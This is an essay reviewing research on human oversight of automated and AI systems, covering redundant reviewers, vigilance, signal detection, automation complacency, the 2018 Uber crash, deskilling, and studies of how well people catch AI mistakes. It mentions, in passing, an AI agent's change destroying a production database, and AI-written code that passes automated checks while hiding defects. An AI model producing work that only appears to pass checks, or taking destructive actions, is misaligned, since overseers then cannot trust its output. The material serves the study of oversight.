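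One critic, Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, made an objection that deserves more credit than it got. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs went wrong in any way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. That is true of a system that must keep working, but some systems can safely stop. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if their two programs disagreed, and the crew could land without them. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between programs turned the signals red. A disagreement between two reviewers of an AI agent's change is useful in the same way, provided that the change can wait.

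(N-version programming fell out of favour partly because of its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply, though programs written by AI models may share errors as well.)

### Two people watching one machine

When a machine gives the first answer, a second person might help guard against automation bias. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 144 students used a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They had to steer, watch gauges and respond when the aircraft passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were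 always right.

On average the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick give the same findings in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), which appears to describe the same experiment and so adds no further evidence.

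The experiment is a weak test of how much a second person could help, because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons. With 48 pairs, a modest benefit could also have gone undetected. But many second reviewers have other work to do, and two people who both wait for the same aid to alert them are likely to miss the same events.

### Can another check make things worse?

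After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who had studied accidents with nuclear weapons, warned that this could make the sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three ways adding a safeguard can reduce safety.

Sagan's first mechanism is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables everything at once. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Similarly, every extra guard might be working for the attackers. The second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to act. If two reviewers relax in this way, and each goes from missing one fault in 100 to missing one in ten, together they miss one in 100 even if their errors are completely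 independent, which is no better than one careful reviewer. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks. For example, a team might let an AI agent work on live systems instead of keeping it in a test environment because two people will approve its changes.

The value of extra guards depends on how much shirking each one causes. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan by changing one assumption in Sagan's model of shirking. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each additional guard. The figures below use these assumptions and also assume that each guard has an independent chance of stopping the attack.

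| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, adding a third guard is slightly harmful and six guards are useless, which is hard to believe of any real site. Bunn's versions look more plausible, but he had no data for them either, and he said that first principles alone could not settle the question. He also pointed out that a larger force can do things a small one cannot, such as making sure nobody is ever alone where a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. Guards are also more likely to stay and fight if they think they can win.

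Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Common-mode error made security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated this problem. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but because Ghaffarzadegan built the model largely from Sagan's hypotheses, it can't show how often these effects occur in real organisations.

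A second guard is worth having in all three versions in the table. In the studies of nurses, inspectors and programs, the second check usually caught something, but seldom as much as it would have if the checks were independent. Sagan's warning applies most to the third or fourth signature on a form, particularly if managers relax other precautions because of it.

### Making checks less alike

A second check is more useful when it is deliberately different from the first. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware engineers work out which failures could affect several components at once and change the design to prevent them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. Reviewers can similarly be given different questions to answer. At PocketOS, a second engineer who reviewed the same instructions to the agent might have approved them as readily as the first, but an engineer assigned to restore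 the database from a backup would have had a good chance of discovering that the backups were stored on the same volume as the data they were meant to protect.

A check can also be blind, meaning that the second person reaches an answer before seeing the first. (Godlee's trial tested a different kind of blinding, hiding the authors' names, which had no effect.) A nurse who calculates the dose independently can find an error that a nurse who is asked "five milligrams, all right?" will probably confirm. But a blind check takes about as long as the original work, so busy staff will be tempted to turn it back into a quick confirmation.

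One remedy for shirking is to hold reviewers separately accountable, with each recording a judgement under their own name and someone testing how good those judgements are. Bunn suggested measuring how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. A company could test its engineers in a similar way by slipping known faults into the changes they review. In Godlee's study, reviewers found no more errors when they had to sign their reviews, so a signature without such a test may achieve little.

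The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect, but the arithmetic strongly supports them. Take the company that makes a thousand irreversible decisions a year and can tolerate one failure in 100,000 decisions. Suppose that every decision contains a fault and that each reviewer misses one fault in 100. If each reviewer depends only on the one before, THERP's equations imply that the company needs twelve reviewers at high dependence and four at low dependence.

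## What happens to people who supervise a machine that is nearly always right?

The estimate of how many reviewers a company needs assumed that a reviewer misses one fault in 100, whether faults are common or rare. This is too optimistic for someone who supervises a machine that is nearly always right. They rarely find a fault, usually have other work to do, and get little practice at the job the machine has taken over. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1940s, first at radar sets and later in control rooms, cockpits and cars.

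### The tasks left over

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. It describes designers who see the operator as unreliable and so automate as much of the job as they can. But designers make errors too, and they can only automate what they know how to specify. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support. These are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

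Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with very few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of watching an automatic controller, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. And the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to form. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this, although an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

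Managers sometimes make operators fill in a log to keep their attention on the machine, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible when a company has installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. Nobody can check the computer's decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the human judgement that the company thought inadequate.

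Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators. The people who first supervised automated plants had usually run them by hand, and she worried that their successors would lack that experience.

Bainbridge supported this with studies by others but measured nothing herself. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained, although the technology had become faster and more reliable. Current thinking about AI still includes her two duties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls them handover and error detection, and adds a more demanding goal, synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either would alone.

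### How long can people keep watching?

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular jumps. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the miss rate rose only slightly after that. Psychologists call this tendency to detect fewer rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

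Bainbridge cites Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. That is a strong reading of the result, since his volunteers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of the test. Whether three-quarters counts as effective depends on the job. Mackworth's signals also came every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than a good automatic system fails.

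Supervising a machine can be stressful, though people often assume that supervisors miss things because the work is undemanding. Drivers who monitored a simulated, partly automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards as time passed, and they described the task as stressful and a heavy workload. Giving supervisors more screens to watch to relieve boredom may therefore make things worse.

### Why rarity alone makes people miss faults

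Even a supervisor who never tires is likely to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, explains why. It treats how well an observer can tell faulty items from sound ones as separate from how readily the observer calls an item faulty.

Suppose a reviewer's impression of how suspicious each item looks is a number, x. For sound items, x has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty items, the distribution has the same shape, but its mean is d′ ("d prime"), which measures the reviewer's sensitivity. The two distributions overlap, so some sound items look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags an item if x is above a threshold, c, called the criterion.

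If a proportion p of the items are faulty, the reviewer keeps the total cost of errors lowest by flagging an item only when x is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

For these two curves, the best criterion is

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′,

and the reviewer catches a proportion Φ(d′ − c) of the faults, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

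A reviewer with d′ = 2 considers a miss as bad as a false alarm. If half the items are faulty, β is 1, its logarithm is 0 and c is 1, so the reviewer catches Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of the faults. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, β is 999 and c is 1 + 6.91/2 = 4.45, so the reviewer catches Φ(−2.45), or 0.7 per cent. If the reviewer instead considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm at that fault rate, β falls to 9.99 and c to 1 + 2.30/2 = 2.15, so the reviewer catches Φ(−0.15), or 44 per cent.

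| Faulty items | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Faults caught | False alarms per 10,000 sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 1,587 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 2.10 | 46% | 179 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.15 | 44% | 157 |

The reviewer is as skilled and attentive in one row as in any other. In the fourth row, it makes sense for the reviewer to miss almost every fault, because keeping the criterion at 1 would produce about 159 false alarms in every 1,000 items and catch less than one fault.

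An employer can get the 84 per cent back by treating a miss as about 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, but must then accept that the reviewer will reject 16 per cent of good work. A company that complains about every delay is in effect telling its reviewers that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Better tools would help by raising d′, but they would have to raise it a lot, to about 4.35, for the reviewer to catch 95 per cent of the faults in the last row.

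The formula gives the optimal policy, but people may not follow it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images similar to those a baggage screener sees. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. The last figure is much lower than the 90 per cent in the table for the same rarity. The task may have been easier than one with a d′ of 2, and people tend to adjust their criterion less than the formula implies. Still, the miss rate rose about fourfold only because tools were rarer.

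Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

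Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff offered a more hopeful explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times start to press the key automatically, and realise a moment too late that they saw something. When volunteers could correct their last answer, rarity had almost no effect on how often they missed targets. But Wolfe's group then used harder images, closer to real baggage, and found that volunteers still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button is easy to add and guards against hasty answers, but it doesn't help when the reviewer never noticed the fault.

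### What happens when the machine has usually worked

In the searches above, people had to find the faults themselves. When a machine finds most of the faults, its supervisor may also stop looking. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it has usually worked.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment on this question in 1993. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what appears to be the same experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected most of the sixteen malfunctions that occurred every ten minutes. The participants had to correct any that it missed.

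For half the participants, the automatic system's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions caught. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The variable-reliability group detected about 82 per cent of the malfunctions that the system missed, compared with about 33 per cent for the constant-reliability group. The gap was small in the first ten minutes and grew after that. When the experimenters switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

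People whose system consistently caught 14 of 16 malfunctions were no more complacent than those whose system consistently caught nine. Consistency seems to have mattered more than the detection rate, at least in this range. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even if automation were at least 99 per cent reliable, but they didn't test that. They had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, so some of the neglect came from following instructions, although both groups had the same instructions.

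In a further test, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do nothing but watch the gauges, and found that they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This result is central to the explanation Parasuraman and Manzey later gave in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Attention is limited, so people who have several tasks give less of it to the one that seems to run well without them. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to check even less.

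Automation bias, in their account, is an overlapping problem that also depends on attention. It produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. The students in Skitka's flight simulator made both kinds. Some people who follow bad advice never look at the evidence against it. Others look at the right gauge but don't take in what it shows, which would explain why requiring reviewers to open a document before approving it doesn't guarantee that they will notice what is wrong with it.

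Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at the most reliable one, and so will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, an experimenter must work out how often people should look and then find that they look less often. This is a good objection to the word "complacency", which suggests a fault of character. But it also means the practical problem is harder to solve, because even a supervisor who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, and telling that person to be less complacent won't help.

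*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the machine failed. These harms were most likely when the system chose the action as well as analysing information. A coding agent goes further, because it also carries out the changes it proposes. But most of the experiments took place in laboratories. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Professionals who know a plant thoroughly may be less vulnerable than students who have only just learned a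 simulation.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator, who sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

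| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly, from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
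| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. It described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

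She had good reason to expect an uneventful drive. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. In the previous 18 months the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with cars driving themselves, but the test car had hit something in only two. She had no reprimands on her record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

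The vigilance decrement does not explain her behaviour, because her attention did not fade slowly. Her longest glance away came about a quarter of an hour into the drive, more than 23 minutes before the crash. Streaming a show at the wheel is a violation in Reason's sense. But a violation that lasts most of a journey, in a car with a camera pointing at the driver, also raises the question of why nobody had noticed such behaviour before.

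Uber could review the recordings but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had gone from two people per car to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A new tablet had made the monitoring simpler, but the NTSB found that removing the second person increased the demands on the first and took away a safeguard. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, which is a reason to doubt that two people would have noticed twice as much, but a colleague in the next seat would still have discouraged the operator from watching television.

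The car's design made matters worse. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could not avoid a collision by braking within its limits after the pause, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber was relying on the operator to handle the emergencies that the software could not.

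The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

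The operator did respond to an alarm about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. But an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact was too late to help her. Even Volvo's warning, which would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact in the simulation, might have been too late without automatic braking.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. That slightly overstates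 the problem in Tempe, because an attentive operator could probably have acted. But Uber relied mainly on one person's attention to prevent a crash, and did little to check whether that person was paying attention.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored the operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on. It also changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying the object. The company told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

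### Do people lose the skill?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. It weakens oversight because the supervisor becomes worse both at taking control and at recognising the machine's mistakes.

Most of the evidence from aviation concerns what pilots can still do without automated help. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had expected both sorts of skill to decay. If mental skills decay first, people who review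 an AI system's reasoning may be at greater risk of losing the skills they need than people whose work is mainly manual.

The medical study that attracted most attention was published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, and it examined colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and a common measure of their skill is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those still done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

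The fall is six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5. It is unlikely to be chance, but the study can't show that lost skill caused it. The researchers did not randomise patients between the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, or made less effort without the tool. Three months is a short time for the nineteen doctors, who were experienced and had done thousands of procedures, to lose skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the result as a signal that needs further testing, because it rests on a single before-and-after study.

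The same review describes a randomised trial in which an AI tool raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Patients may be better off if the tool is always available, even when their doctors have become worse at finding growths without it. The deskilling matters when the tool is unavailable, or when it misses a growth and the doctor is the only other check.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, extends the argument to office work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing missing clauses. The piece claims that many overseers could no longer do the job themselves, but does not measure how many. This is a reasonable extrapolation from Bainbridge, but so far there is little direct evidence for it. The effect on beginners who have never drafted a contract unaided is harder to measure, because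 studies that compare skill before and after the arrival of AI cannot detect the absence of skills that somebody never had.

### What keeps supervisors alert?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Some kinds of training and task design reduce these problems, but none removes them.

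Being told that a machine can fail has little effect compared with seeing it fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This result is easier to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training if "training" there means lectures and warnings. Lessons on automation bias only partly helped Skitka's students, which puts that result somewhere between the two.

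Accountability can also help. In another simulator experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. An engineer whose manager asks only how many changes they approved this week is accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

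People monitor well when they have nothing else to do, so the most direct remedy is to give the supervisor fewer tasks. This is expensive, because a company usually automates a task to free somebody for other work. Even with fewer tasks, the supervisor would need regular relief, because the vigilance decrement limits how long one person can watch.

Variable reliability kept people alert in the laboratory, but no sensible designer would make a machine less reliable for part of the day. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate would also make operators distrust the machine. She suggested that operators take control by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea was "laughable". Later work supports her. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people detected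 the automation's failures better after doing the task themselves for ten minutes. The earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues also found no sustained loss of performance when people took tasks back after ten minutes of automation, although ten minutes is too short for people to forget much.

Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting a target when they returned to searching for rare ones. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. Both methods change what people expect to find, so they help people overcome a reluctance to flag things, but they cannot help a reviewer recognise a fault that looks exactly like sound work.

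Designers can also rely less on people noticing failures. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that need a quick response, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of gradually. Someone still has to check that the alarms work, and frequent false alarms will teach people to ignore them. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, however expensive. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

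## How well do people catch the errors of AI systems?

Operators of older machines watched gauges, radar screens and roads, where a fault usually looked different from normal operation. AI systems now produce diagnoses, program code and written advice, and a wrong answer can look much like a right one. Researchers measure how many wrong answers people catch by planting errors in an AI's output, as Godlee and colleagues planted weaknesses in a paper for reviewers.

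### What would count as success?

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of human oversight. The first is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is whether they do at least as well as the person would unaided. A hospital that could let the AI decide by itself needs the first test to find out whether adding a doctor improves the results, while one still deciding whether to buy the AI needs the second to find out whether its doctors would do worse with it.

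Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right a proportion a of the time. The person overseeing it overrules a proportion f of its right answers and a proportion c of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one, so the accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The pair beats the AI only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one; if it is right 99 per cent of the time, more than 99 times as likely. The table assumes a person who overrules 5 per cent of the AI's right answers and would be right 80 per cent of the time unaided.

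| AI's accuracy | Share of wrong answers the person must catch to beat the AI | Share the person must catch to match their own unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 5% | 65% |
| 70% | More than 12% | 45% |
| 90% | More than 45% | None |
| 95% | More than 95% | None |
| 99% | Impossible | None |

As the AI improves, it becomes easier for the person and the AI together to do as well as the person alone, and harder for them to do better than the AI alone. With the AI in the last row, this person adds more errors by wrongly correcting the AI than they could remove by catching every error it makes.

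Both tests count all errors equally, but an overseer's employer might not. An engineer who wrongly blocks fifty harmless changes and stops one that would have deleted a database makes the process less accurate, but is probably still worth employing. Experiments that score only accuracy can therefore undervalue someone whose job is to prevent rare disasters.

### When do pairs gain?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. People working with AI can still do better than they would have alone, even if they do worse than the AI alone.

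Pairing people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and reduced it when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan's account of the work, combinations were more promising for creating content. This is the pattern one would expect from the formula. Someone who is better at a task than the AI can often tell when it is wrong, but someone who is worse will often disagree with it because they are wrong themselves. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. As models improve, adding a person will presumably lower accuracy on more tasks.

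In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors using GPT-4 may have scored lower than the model alone because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found a similar pattern, with doctors and AI together doing no better than the AI alone.

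Breast screening is the best counterexample. In a trial of 105,934 Swedish women that Sánchez describes, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, a sign of missed cancers, were no more common with AI. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on it.

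Sánchez suggests that a person and an AI work well together when the person can easily check the AI's output. A radiologist can check a marked region of an image in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He presents this only as a hypothesis, but it also fits the double-checking of medicines, where a second nurse was far better at spotting a wrong vial than a wrong dose.

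### A trusted system that starts to fail

Laws and manuals often rely on people to notice when a system stops working. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 48 participants. The researchers describe all the participants as physicians, but 37.5 per cent were final-year medical students and only 23 per cent were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

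The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that they became less accurate over time. The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. In the first ten, they did better than participants had done before seeing the AI's advice but worse than the AI alone, so they must have overruled nearly one in ten of its right answers, and possibly more. In the other thirty, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done before seeing its advice.

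The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so 58 per cent is also the share of its wrong answers that participants rejected, and they agreed with the other 42 per cent. Some of that agreement was ordinary error, because heart sounds are hard to classify. But unaided accuracy held steady across the four sets, so the AI's advice must have caused the decline.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants who classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer also became less confident in those first classifications, although they were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a system advertised as 96 per cent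 accurate doubted themselves rather than the system.

A participant could have noticed the failure by counting disagreements. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would disagree about 26 times in 100 with an AI that is 90 per cent accurate, if their errors were independent, and 80 times in 100 with an AI that is always wrong. But a disagreement doesn't show who is mistaken, and people busy classifying heart sounds are unlikely to keep count.

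The collapse was faster and more complete than most real failures. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, although a doctor in a clinic could also use the patient's symptoms and history. The study found no effect of professional experience, but it included only eleven experienced doctors, too few to detect a modest effect.

Hospitals have overlooked a comparable failure in a system they were using. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors, who saw the alerts one patient at a time, might have noticed the false alarms, but they could not have estimated from the alerts how many cases the model missed.

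Other errors are invisible in any single case. An American algorithm that selected patients for extra care predicted how much they would cost instead of how ill they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised their share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm worked as its developers had built it to, and a doctor who reviewed one recommendation at a time could not have seen the pattern.

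### Code that passes the checks

Programmers have better conditions for oversight than those doctors, because they can run an AI's code and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks using a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it visibly failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that kept it from meeting the requirements. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, test it or question the agent.

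The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they were sure.

Few of them were simply lazy. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

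| What the programmer did | Number of the 71 attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

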